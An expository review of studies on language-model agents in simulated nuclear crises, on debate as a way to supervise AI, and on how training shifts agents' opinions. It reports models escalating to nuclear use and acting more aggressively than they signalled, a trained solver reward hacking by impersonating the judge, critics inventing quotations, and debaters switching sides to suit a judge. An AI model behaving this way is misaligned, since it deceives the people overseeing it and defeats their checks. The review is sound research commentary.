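When an agent chooses a nuclear-level action, there is also a 5 to 15% chance of an accident, in which the program raises the action by one to three steps. Only the side that had the accident learns that it was unintended.

### Nuclear use without concessions

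The table shows how often each model reached four levels. Each model took a side 14 times, counting both sides when it played itself.

| Model | Nuclear signaling (125+) | Tactical level (450+) | Strategic threats (850+) | Full nuclear war (1000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Payne reports that 95% of games saw tactical nuclear use. That figure may be slightly too high, because it seems to count every action at 450 or above. A threat against cities is at 850, so the count could include games in which no agent used a nuclear weapon. Payne mentions three cases in which such threats didn't have their full effect because nobody had yet used nuclear weapons.

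News coverage may have added to the confusion. King's College London's announcement, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), uses the same percentage for nuclear signaling, which is much milder. Both sides used nuclear signaling in 95% of the 21 games, and at least one side did in all of them.

Agents sometimes reduced the violence, but none chose any of the eight concessions. The mildest action they took was returning their forces to their pre-crisis positions, which accounted for 6.9% of choices.

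### Deadlines

Nine games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had a deadline of between 12 and 20 turns. Leaving out the games in which a model played itself, the models won:

| Model | Without a deadline | With a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 (100%) | 2 of 6 (33%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 (0%) | 6 of 8 (75%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 (25%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |

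GPT-5.2 usually stayed restrained in games without a deadline, even as it lost territory, but it reached the tactical nuclear level in every game that had one. In a contest over mineral deposits, it was behind on the last turn and wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous, but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". It then used a tactical nuclear weapon and won.

Opponents often failed to anticipate GPT-5.2's shift from restraint to escalation. In one 12-turn game, Claude was well ahead on turn 11 and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic strike and won.

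The deadline may not be the only cause, because the games with deadlines also used different scenarios. In one, agents were told that the side that hesitated faced annihilation and that success required "decisive nuclear action". In another, they were told that all options had to be considered despite the nuclear taboo. The scenarios without deadlines mostly concerned reputation and influence.

The mineral scenario is better evidence for a deadline effect, since it didn't mention nuclear weapons or national survival. Whoever held more territory on turn 15 would get all the deposits. GPT-5.2 won both of its games in that scenario, reaching at least the tactical nuclear level each time. Measuring the effect properly would require running the same scenario with and without a deadline, and the 21 games include no such comparison.

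These results don't suggest that each company's models have a stable strategic style, although Payne sees strong parallels with how earlier models played the prisoner's dilemma. GPT-4o-mini became more cooperative when a prisoner's dilemma game was likely to end soon, while GPT-5.2 became more aggressive near a deadline in the nuclear crises. Claude went from the most forgiving model to the one that most often made strategic nuclear threats. The newer models and the different game could both have contributed to these changes.

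### Accidents

Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games and had a large effect on the most extreme results. GPT-5.2 never chose full nuclear war, but reached it in two games when accidents raised its actions from 950 and 725 to 1000. Only Gemini chose full nuclear war deliberately.

These accidents may also have helped GPT-5.2 win. Both games ended on the turn of the accident, with GPT-5.2 destroying its opponent. In the second game, it had been losing territory and was preparing for one more turn. Payne describes this as GPT-5.2 exploiting its reputation for restraint, but its signal that turn was also 725, so it had announced the action it chose.

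After an accident, no agent told its opponent that the escalation was unintended, even though the prompt suggested that they consider doing so. Opponents treated accidents as deliberate. Payne compares this to the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain other people's actions by their character and overlook their circumstances.

The opponents' guess may have been reasonable, however, because agents often exceeded their signals on purpose. Claude did what it had signaled 84% of the time at low levels, but its action was more aggressive than its signal in 60 to 70% of cases above level 200. The chance of an accident was at most 15%, so an opponent who assumed Claude meant to escalate would usually have been right.

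### Do threats work?

Threats seldom made an opponent back down. Agents issued 285 explicit conditional threats, and the opponent de-escalated on the next turn in 27% of cases. Opponents de-escalated 25% of the time after nuclear-level actions of any kind. For actions at the tactical level or above, the paper gives the figure as 18% in one place and 14% in another.

Payne concludes that threats provoke counter-escalation more often than compliance. The figures for conditional threats don't quite show this, because the other 73% of cases include opponents who carried on as before. The figures also lack a comparison with turns when nobody made a threat. If opponents de-escalated only 10% of the time on those turns, threats would look fairly effective.

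Another problem is that the figures for nuclear use can include only cases in which the game continued for at least one more turn, so a nuclear strike that won the game immediately didn't count as a success or a failure.

Payne also argues that credibility can speed up a conflict. When Claude played itself, each side considered the other highly credible, and the game ended in a knockout after seven turns. The two GPT-5.2 agents also considered each other highly credible, but their game lasted all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signaling. Credibility therefore doesn't explain the difference between the two games, which also used different scenarios.

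### What the rules reward

The rules help explain why agents escalated so much. The side with the higher action gains territory, so an agent can win by escalating further than its opponent. Agents couldn't see the numbers behind the ladder, but they could see the territorial balance and often discussed it when choosing an action.

Another rule made the first use of nuclear weapons more attractive, because one tactical strike made later threats much more valuable. Until either side had used a nuclear weapon, the program counted a threat against cities (850) as only 350 when calculating territory. Against an opponent fighting an all-out conventional war (100), the threat therefore produced a gap of 250 before any nuclear use and 750 afterward.

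Concessions all have negative values, so an agent that makes one loses territory unless its opponent makes a larger one. Payne suggests that the models' training may have made them unable to give in, or that they saw any concession as disastrous for their reputation, but a simpler explanation is that conceding was a bad move in this game.

The scenarios also gave agents reasons to worry about their reputations. In one, backing down would cause allies to defect. In another, the agent playing the declining power read that "appearing weak will accelerate your decline". When Claude argued that a declining power must not look weak, it was largely repeating its prompt. Payne counts such reasoning as support for theories about how declining powers behave, but the support is weak because the prompt already contained the theory.

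The same is true of some judgments about opponents. GPT-5.2 described Gemini's leadership as prone to "erratic, dramatic gestures", which closely matched the game's profile of Beta's leader. Payne points out that models played both states and kept their distinctive styles. This makes the profiles a less likely cause of the differences between models, but they could still have made all the models more suspicious.

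The rules didn't force agents to escalate, though. In the alliance scenario, Claude and Gemini reached 850 and Claude and GPT-5.2 reached 575, but two GPT-5.2 agents never went above 125. Each pairing played only one game, but the results suggest that the outcome depended heavily on which models were playing.

### A memory for betrayals

Payne's agents could normally see their opponent's signals and actions from only the last five turns. But if an opponent took a nuclear-level action far beyond what it had signaled, the program stored the event in a separate "betrayal memory". It reduced the event's weight by about 15% each turn, leaving roughly half after four turns and a fifth after ten.

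The game had no equivalent memory for kept promises or restraint. An opponent that behaved well for ten turns could therefore still appear in the prompt as a traitor, while its earlier good behavior had disappeared. This resembles the worst-example loop among people, in which each side comes to know the other by its worst acts. But the program selected the examples, so the game doesn't show whether agents would focus on the worst acts themselves.

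Betrayal memory could also make accidents worse. If an accident makes an agent's action go far beyond what it signaled, the opponent sees what looks like a deliberate betrayal and keeps seeing it for many turns.

Payne included this feature because people also remember intense events longer than ordinary ones. That is reasonable for simulating human leaders, but measuring the feature's effect would require running the game without it. Payne also leaves for future work whether different prompts would make agents more restrained. Akata and colleagues' result suggests testing a prompt that reminds agents that an opponent's escalation may have been a mistake.

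### Crises without a rule that rewards escalation

Other researchers have found less escalation under different rules. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes games between two nuclear powers with a long-standing border dispute. The researchers expected escalation because of the results of Rivera and colleagues and Payne, but the two states avoided war, although they carried out nuclear demonstrations. In a second game, one side received new tactical nuclear weapons, and the states again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. The players set their own agendas in both games, which supports the idea that an assigned goal matters, but two games are very little evidence.

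Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, ran a much larger test without an opponent or any points to win. They gave eight models 151 short scenarios written by experts, about half of which described crises that could escalate. In the crisis scenarios, a model advised a real nuclear-armed country and chose one of five options: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The models gave about 380,000 answers across all the scenarios, including variations and repeats.

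In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers. Threats were much more common, at 8 to 22% depending on the model. Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% of the time when advising the United States. Some of this difference may reflect the countries' actual policies, since models advising China often mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

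Jensen and colleagues also tested language similar to that in some of Payne's scenarios. They told the models that the country's survival was at stake and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike. This significantly increased nuclear choices for only three of the eight models, by 4 to 8 percentage points. Alarming language alone therefore seems unlikely to explain the high rates in Payne's games. The win condition and the repeated exchanges with an opponent are more likely explanations, though the two studies also used mostly different models.

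The benchmark also shows the risk of relying on a single game. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24% of them, the five answers even disagreed about whether to go nuclear at all, by threat or by use. Payne usually ran only one game for a given pair of models in a given scenario, and some of those games could easily have gone differently.

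None of these studies shows how a real government would behave. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* argues that abstract contests between models offer little insight into real escalation. It proposes detailed scenarios, such as a conflict over Taiwan in 2030, and gives the model material on military doctrine, past crises and human wargames. This would make the setting more realistic, but the choice of material could steer the model.

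### Asking for restraint in another language

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tests whether the language of a prompt affects a model's willingness to launch a nuclear attack. The model advises a country that has nuclear weapons and faces an opponent that doesn't. It chooses only the last move, after nine rounds of rising tension. Launching guarantees victory with no risk of retaliation. The prompt says that the country's leaders expect to win, and it doesn't mention civilians or ethics.

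The history is the same in every run, so differences between languages can't come from how the opponent behaves. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, switching from English to Japanese made a large difference except when its country was losing:

| Situation | Launches in English | Launches in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Losing, and can win only by launching | 97% | 90% |
| Level with the opponent | 93% | 17% |
| Winning, so launching is unnecessary | 40% | 0% |

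Two other Claude models also launched less often in Japanese, as did Gemini 3.1 Pro when its country was already winning. But five other models launched in most runs whatever the language. GPT-5.2 launched in every English run, even when it was already winning. In Payne's games, it never deliberately chose full nuclear war, so its restraint there may have depended partly on the opponent's ability to strike back.

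Touchent then told Claude Sonnet 4.6 which language to reason in, in the situation where launching was unnecessary. With an English prompt, it launched 93% of the time when told to reason in English and 37% when told to reason in Japanese. Touchent concludes that the language of reasoning drives the effect. The comparison is fair because both prompts specified a reasoning language. Without such an instruction, Claude had launched in 40% of English runs, so telling it to reason in Japanese mostly avoided the increase caused by the English instruction. The rate fell to 7% only when the prompt was also in Japanese.

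## Two models debating before a judge

When two models argue in front of a judge, each tends to become more confident that it is winning, even against a copy of itself. This doesn't necessarily undermine debate as a way to supervise AI, because the method depends on the judge recognizing the truth, not on the debaters having realistic confidence. Debate has helped judges most clearly when the debaters could see evidence that the judge couldn't. It has failed when judges were swayed by style, held on to false beliefs or followed a majority.

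### Why a lie should lose

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate for questions that are too hard for a person to judge directly. Two models each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A judge picks a winner, and training rewards that model and penalizes the other. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

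Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, are asked where someone should go on vacation. Alice recommends Alaska, and Bob recommends Bali. Alice replies that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to compare everything about the two places, because each debater has a reason to raise the strongest objection to the other's answer.

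The same approach can check an answer that would take too long to verify in full. Suppose Alice says how many prime numbers there are below about one million. She must also say how many are in each half of that range. If her total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half in two, and so on. After 20 splits, one number is left, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. If Alice's total was right, Bob has no wrong half to point to.

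To make this precise, Irving and colleagues replace the judge with a quick procedure $H$ that returns 1 to accept a case and 0 to reject it. In a debate with one statement each, Alice can win on question $q$ if

$$\exists x\,\forall y\;\; H(q,x,y)=1 ,$$

which means that she has a statement $x$ that the judge accepts whatever reply $y$ Bob makes. With perfect players and enough rounds, debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Without an opponent, the same judge could handle only problems whose solutions are quick to check.

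For this result to hold, the honest debater might have to simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps, which is impractical. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which an honest debater can win in a manageable number of steps, even if the dishonest one uses exponentially many.

### What the judge needs

A real judge has to get the final, simplest claim right and set aside prior beliefs. Irving and colleagues worry about *belief bias*, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already accepts its conclusion. The judge must also rule against a debater who has one point refuted, even if another of that debater's points sounded convincing.

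The two debaters should be about equally capable, since a much weaker one might miss the other's mistakes, and the evidence they reveal must be genuine. In the first experiment, one program argued for the true label of a handwritten digit and another for a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels to a judge that couldn't see the image. With six pixels, the judge was right 88.9% of the time, compared with 59.4% when the pixels were random. The program arguing for the false label could choose misleading pixels but couldn't fake them, and it had to commit to one label at the start. Without that rule about committing, the judge's accuracy was 74.4%.

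In the original proposal, debaters choose their own answers and may agree. Many later experiments assign the sides, so one debater has to defend a wrong answer. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) also dropped the rule that a judge must vote against any debater caught lying. Both changes make the method more like an ordinary contest between advocates.

### Ten models bet on themselves

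*When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) examines how debaters judge their own chances of winning. Ten models debated six policy motions under four conditions, with 60 debates per condition. Every debater gave an opening speech, a rebuttal and a closing speech, and after each speech it bet between 0 and 100 on its chance of winning.

In the first condition, different models debated each other. In the other three, each model debated a copy of itself and was told that its opponent was equally capable. In one of these three, both debaters were also told that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, and in another they could see each other's bets, which were otherwise private.

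| Condition | Opening bet | Rebuttal bet | Closing bet | Both sides ended above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9 | 77.7 | 83.3 | 61.7% of debates |
| Identical models | 64.1 | 69.1 | 75.2 | 35.0% |
| Identical models, told the odds were even | 50.0 | 55.8 | 57.1 | 0% |
| Identical models, bets public | 63.5 | 69.4 | 74.2 | 33.3% |

Telling the debaters that the odds were even eliminated cases where both claimed more than a 75% chance of winning, but their bets still rose by 7 points, mostly between the opening and the rebuttal.

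Prompting debaters to consider why their opponent might win worked better, limiting the rise to about 3 points. Their confidence was still high at the end, when their bets averaged 70.

### Why the bets should sum to about 100

Only one side can win, so the two sides' chances of winning must add up to 100%. If both debaters had the same information and judged it well, their bets would also add up to 100%.

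Prasad and Nguyen therefore call two high bets a logical impossibility. This is slightly too strong, because the debaters didn't have quite the same information. Each placed its final bet after writing its own closing speech but before reading the other's, so both could reasonably think they had finished well.

The average bet is a firmer test. Well-calibrated debaters win 80% of the time when they bet 80, and likewise for other bets, so their average bet equals their win rate. Half of all debaters win, so the average bet should be 50. In debates between different models, it was 83.3 by the end, so the two bets in a debate added up to about 167 on average.

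Two well-calibrated debaters could both bet above 75 in at most one debate in three. Their bets above 75 must win at least three times out of four, so at most one can lose for every three that win. Three debates have only three winners, so at most one of these bets can lose. When both debaters bet above 75, one of them loses, so this can happen in at most one of the three debates. In debates between different models, it happened in nearly two out of three.

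People are overconfident in debates too. Prasad and Nguyen cite a study of American college debaters, who put their chances of winning at 65% on average. But the students' estimates varied much more than the models', which suggests that the students paid more attention to the particular debate.

### Escalation or advocacy?

A model can bet that it will win a debate without agreeing with the motion it argues for, just as a lawyer can expect to win a case without thinking that the client is innocent. Prasad and Nguyen didn't ask the models what they thought of the motions before and after the debates, so the experiment can't show whether any model's opinion became more extreme.

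The study also provides little evidence of escalation. If each debater's confidence had been raising the other's, it should have risen more when they could see each other's bets. It rose by 10.7 points with public bets and 11.1 points with private ones. The researchers didn't measure whether the speeches became more hostile.

A simpler explanation is that a model told to advocate for a position becomes surer of its case as it writes more in support of it. Testing this would require having debaters write all three speeches without reading their opponent's. Another useful control would be a neutral model that reads the same transcripts and estimates each side's chances of winning.

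Confidence can also rise in cooperative debates. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), two models discussed questions about cause and effect until they agreed. A model that changed its mind usually became much more confident, and one that defended its answer didn't become less confident. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) found that agents' confidence after a second round correlated at 0.69 with their first-round confidence, but at only 0.10 with whether they were right. Models' confidence therefore seems to be a poor guide to how an argument is going, whether or not they have a side to defend.

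The rules of Prasad and Nguyen's debates also made it harder to attack a position that nobody took, a common partisan habit. In the rebuttal, debaters had to quote the opponent's exact claim before answering it. The experiment therefore doesn't show how fairly the models would have represented each other without this rule.

### Early tests with a hidden text

Prasad and Nguyen couldn't establish who had won their debates. Their AI judges often disagreed with each other, and sometimes changed their verdicts when they judged the same debate again. To find out whether debate helps a judge, researchers need questions with known answers.

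*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions about short stories that the debaters could read but the judge couldn't. It mainly compared debate with *consultancy*, in which the judge questions a single model that argues for one answer. That answer is correct half the time.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
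| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The researchers then made the models more persuasive by having them generate several arguments and keeping the one most likely to persuade a judge. This made judges more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancy, where no opponent could reply.

As a safeguard, however, a program marked which of the debaters' quotations appeared in the story, and judges were told to trust only those. Much of the benefit may have come from seeing the relevant passages.

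*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to mathematics, coding and logic. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant was randomly assigned a side to argue. But when judges could see the same material as the debaters, debate was not consistently better than having the judge answer alone.

Consultancy is also easy to beat, since half the time the judge hears only a case for the wrong answer. A harder baseline gives the judge one consultant's case for each answer, without rebuttals. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), a study that tried several baselines found this kind the strongest. If it does nearly as well as debate, judges benefit mainly from hearing both sides rather than from the rebuttals.

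### Judges who already have an opinion

People who judge political or scientific claims rarely start out neutral. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with differing beliefs judged claims about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested both people and models on lesser-known scientific and technological topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The judges chose between a true and a false statement before and after the debate:

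| Judge | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. People who heard a single consultant didn't improve, going from 51.3% to 48.8%.

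The paper's title makes the contrast between people and models sound sharper than it is. The human judges started below 50%, so even guessing afterward would have improved their score. The percentages imply about 92 judges, too few to rule out luck as the explanation for their final accuracy of 57.6%. Most of the models already knew the answers and had little room to improve, but that can't explain why Gemma ended up slightly below chance.

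Debate could also push judges further apart. The researchers told some copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a true general belief about the topic and others to hold a false one. After both groups read the same set of debates, accuracy rose from 91.2% to 97.1% among those with the true belief and fell from 10.9% to 3.9% among those with the false one. This is opinion polarization, although the prompt had given the judges their opinions. Copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro with false beliefs instead became more accurate, rising from 3.5% to 20.2%.

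### Persuasive arguments for the wrong answer

Debaters can also win over a judge with rhetoric. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each read a debate about who was guilty in a detective story. In most versions, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches to use a rhetorical trick: more words, impressive jargon, logical fallacies (including straw men), or an early claim that anchored the reader's judgment. The facts of the story didn't change.

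The four tricks moved judgments toward the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether that side was right or wrong. Estimates for individual tricks ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was significant by itself, so it isn't clear that straw men in particular work. Only 30% of readers correctly identified the side using a trick. They chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for other readers.

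The study's design may exaggerate the danger in two ways. First, the researchers kept only rewritten debates that had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge. Second, only one side used a trick, whereas in training both debaters could learn to use them, and some of the effect might cancel out.

Judges were also right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues treat this as an effect of speaking order, but the order was fixed within each of the four stories, so the difference may have arisen because two of the stories were harder.

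*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) provides more direct evidence on whether models argue better for the truth. Models tried to persuade people of true and false claims, and arguing for the truth helped them less than it helped human persuaders. When people were unsure of the answer, models were equally persuasive for true and false claims. People are likely to be unsure about the questions for which they would need debate, so the method depends heavily on the opposing debater to expose the falsehood.

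### Letting models choose what to argue

Letting debaters choose their sides could keep them from having to defend falsehoods, but if they know the judge's politics, both may argue for the side the judge favors. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, let four models choose sides on 145 moral and other subjective questions. When the models first read a description of a judge who was likely to disagree with them, they frequently switched to the side the judge would favor. They rarely switched when they had no description.

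The models won more often when they argued for positions they had held beforehand. Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But the judge, another language model, picked the same side of a question about 78 to 86% of the time no matter which models were arguing. The debaters may have won more often with their own opinions because the judge already shared them.

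When models argued against their own opinions, a second AI judge rated their arguments as clearer, more relevant and more focused on attacking the opponent. An aggressive style might therefore be a sign that a model doesn't believe its argument, though a judge would need to know how that model usually argues to notice the difference.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) instead let the critic choose whether to agree with another model's solution to a coding or logic problem. A weaker judge then decided whether the solution was correct. Debate improved the judge's decisions for three of five pairs of models, compared with hearing only from the model that wrote the solution, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions.

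Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognizing correct solutions and the judge checked what the critic had written. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge took the critic's objections on trust and checked less itself. Rebuttals made no measurable difference. A single independent critique provided most of the benefit, so judges may not need a long argument between two committed opponents.

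### Training the debaters to win

The models in these experiments had not been specially trained to debate. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. In the ordinary version, the model had to convince the judge that its solution was right. In the debate version, it also faced a critic, which was the same model in a different role. The solver's reward was the share of the judge's votes it won, and the critic received the rest.

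Without a critic, the solver learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, a behavior called *reward hacking*. Late in training, nearly all its solutions contained remarks that impersonated the judge or the critic. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and held up much better as training continued. Accuracy reached 77.3% with training on the correct answers, which a real overseer wouldn't have.

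The researchers prompted the critic to confirm correct solutions but didn't reward it for doing so, and by the end of training it rarely conceded. With no length limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate. Even with a limit of 150 words, it became more aggressive and used bold type and emphatic language.

With a weakened judge, the critic often bluffed, inventing quotations and falsely accusing the solver of misreading the problem. When the solver could reply, it too used capital letters and accusations. This exchange of hostile messages is the closest these debates came to escalation. Yet the judge was more accurate when the solver could reply. The researchers describe the hostility from reading transcripts and give no rates, so it's hard to tell how common it was or whether it affected the verdicts.

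### Cooperative debate and the wrong majority

Researchers also use the word "debate" for a cooperative method that has no judge. Several agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own until they agree. The main danger here is that agents give up their positions too easily, rather than defending them too stubbornly.

*Group Perspective Matters* (2026) measured how often agents running on the small model Qwen3-8B switched to the majority's answer. In ordinary cooperative debate, agents in a correct minority switched to the wrong answer in 23 to 51% of cases, depending on the test, while agents in a wrong minority switched to the correct one in 65 to 79%. The agents were therefore more likely to switch when the majority was right, but they still abandoned many correct answers.

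This kind of conformity can raise average accuracy because majorities are usually right on questions that models can handle. A simple vote might raise it just as much. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) cites research in which debate was no more accurate than independent answers combined in the same way. Groups on fixed networks did improve at mathematics, but these agents could not work through the problems before giving their first answers.

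An agent may adopt its peers' answer without being convinced by it. In *Silent Dissent* (2026), agents answered questions that required two steps of reasoning, and then scripted peers unanimously gave a wrong answer. The internal activity of agents that switched to the wrong answer still represented the intermediate fact behind their original answer. A unanimous result can therefore overstate how far the agents agree.

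When the researchers hid agents' own earlier answers from them, the share of agents running on Qwen3.5-4B that gave in rose from 8% to 89%. The agents in the fixed-network experiment by El and colleagues couldn't see their previous answers either, which may have made them easier to sway.

Conformity can also affect a panel of judges. In their 2026 study, Carro and colleagues had three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discuss a debate before giving a verdict. Judges in the minority changed their answers 25% of the time, compared with 8% for those in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the minority rate was 54% and the majority rate 5%, and the discussion lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

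Judges in the minority were also more likely to give up a correct answer than a wrong one (26% against 18%). In panels of seven judges drawn from five models, they were less likely to do so (11% against 28%), and discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. Discussion after a debate did not improve human judges' accuracy. Combining their separate votes, weighted by confidence, produced the highest human accuracy in the study, 65.3%.

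### Which partisan habits would mislead a judge?

A debater's commitment to a side shouldn't by itself harm the judge's decision. If debaters conformed as readily as the agents in cooperative debates, the judge might hear both agree on a mistake. The method needs an opponent that is motivated to find flaws, but that opponent can still concede. The critics in the experiment by Elasky and colleagues were free to agree and could still be useful.

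Overconfidence is harmless if it stays private, but it would weaken some versions of debate. When an argument combines several pieces of uncertain evidence, Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point so that the other side can challenge any overstatement. They also expect a debater to resign when it has no good reply left. Models that always think they are winning would report too much confidence and wouldn't resign.

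Debaters are meant to attack the weakest point in each other's case. This resembles nutpicking, which is unfair in a political quarrel because most members of a group aren't responsible for what its worst member said, but a debater is responsible for every claim it makes, so refuting its weakest one is legitimate. The tactic becomes harmful when a debater distorts or invents its opponent's claim and the judge can't check. Verified quotations, or a rule that debaters must quote each other exactly, offer some protection.

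It is less clear whether hostility affects the judge's verdict. In the debates that Kenton and colleagues describe, accusations and capital letters appeared alongside false claims, so the effect of hostility can't be separated from the effect of the false claims. A direct test would be to write the same arguments in a civil and an insulting tone and compare the verdicts.

A partisan judge is probably more dangerous than partisan debaters. An opponent can expose a debater's false claim, but that does little good if the judge is already inclined to believe it. Training would then reward debaters for appealing to the judge's side, and the models that chose their positions to suit the judge did so even without such training.

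## What training does to hostility and conformity

Training changes the model itself, so it can affect every agent that runs on it, whereas a persona or a prompt for openness changes only what the model reads. In most of the experiments below, researchers *fine-tuned* models (trained them further on a smaller set of examples) and then watched them argue, persuade or bargain. Training changed which opinions agents drifted toward and how easily they gave way. Training on an audience's choices also made political messages more divisive. These experiments provide more evidence about conformity than hostility, and none measured whether training makes replies harsher from one turn to the next.

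### Moving the opinion that agents drift toward

Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, ran an early test of whether the model's leaning causes agents to change their stated opinions. They had a language model write 40 Republican and 40 Democratic personas with opposed views on gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. One agent from each party then debated each topic with a "default" agent, whose persona was only "You are an American". Before the debate and after each round, every agent rated the seriousness of the problem from 0 to 10. The ratings were kept out of the conversation so they couldn't influence it.

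In the main runs, which used GPT-3.5, the default agent barely moved and the partisans drifted toward it. The default agent leaned Democratic on every topic except immigration, so Republican agents moved the most. The drift continued when the researchers removed the default agent, and even two Republican agents became more moderate when they talked to each other. As with the paired agents in the experiment by Piao and colleagues, this suggests that the drift came from the model's leaning rather than from persuasion. By contrast, the researchers cite an English study in which discussion between like-minded human partisans increased polarization.

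To test the cause, Taubenfeld and colleagues changed the political leaning of Mistral 7B, a small open model. They had a Republican persona answer 100 political questions 20 times each, then trained the model on the 2,000 answers in less than ten minutes. When they repeated the debates with the original personas, all the agents' ratings moved toward the Republican view, including the Democrats'. Training on Democratic answers moved ratings the other way or left them almost unchanged.

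At the end of the racism debate, the default agent rated the problem 8.4 before training and between 5.1 and 1.9 afterward, depending on how many of the model's weights the training could adjust. The training that produced the largest drop also lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test from 59.0% to 48.6%. But damage to the model's general abilities doesn't explain the shift, because a version that also learned to prefer Republican answers to Democratic ones rated the problem 0.4 and still scored 57.0%.

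This is good evidence that the model's leaning still influences an agent that has a persona. It is weaker evidence about the effect of conversation, because the experiment had no run in which partisan agents reconsidered their positions alone. The training questions also covered the debate topics, so the model learned new positions on them directly.

### Do newer models drift too?

Later experiments found similar drift, though not in every setting. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), agents running on DeepSeek-R1 gave similar ratings whichever party they represented, and Republican agents generally shifted more than Democratic ones. *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues, 2026) found that the opinion a group settled on depended strongly on the topic and the model's biases, and hardly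 at all on the agents' starting opinions.

Newer models' opinions can also be very stable. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had agents discuss 50 opinion questions in groups of two or three, using GPT-5.6 models, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling. Depending on the group, agents reported strong agreement in 71 to 96% of replies when told to be friendly and in 10 to 19% when told to be hostile. Yet they ended with their original answer in more than 90% of comparisons, so a hostile tone was a poor sign of whether anyone had changed position.

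This is consistent with the earlier result, because Qian's agents had no partisan personas. An agent without a persona already starts at the model's leaning, as did the default agent that barely moved. A fairer comparison would give partisan personas to the newer models.

*User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (Elbouanani, Taleb et al., 2026) is a more recent test of training. The study measured how often a model accepted simulated users' arguments. Models accepted more from left-leaning users than from right-leaning ones, even when both defended the same position. For instance, a left-leaning user might oppose a tax increase because it burdens workers, and a right-leaning user might oppose it because the state is overreaching.

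The researchers then fine-tuned models on Wikipedia or on Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by the AI model Grok, using 52,304 articles that appear in both. The choice of encyclopedia could largely erase or reverse the difference in how the models responded to left-leaning and right-leaning users. So training on reference articles can change whose arguments a model accepts, even when the training data contains no partisan answers to imitate.

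### Learning from people who don't give in

Fine-tuning can also make agents less conformist. *DEBATE* (Chuang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) collected discussions among 2,788 Americans in 697 groups of four. Participants gave a private opinion on a six-point scale, exchanged posts and chat messages with each of the other three in turn, then gave their opinion again. The researchers created an agent to match each participant and had the agents hold the same discussions.

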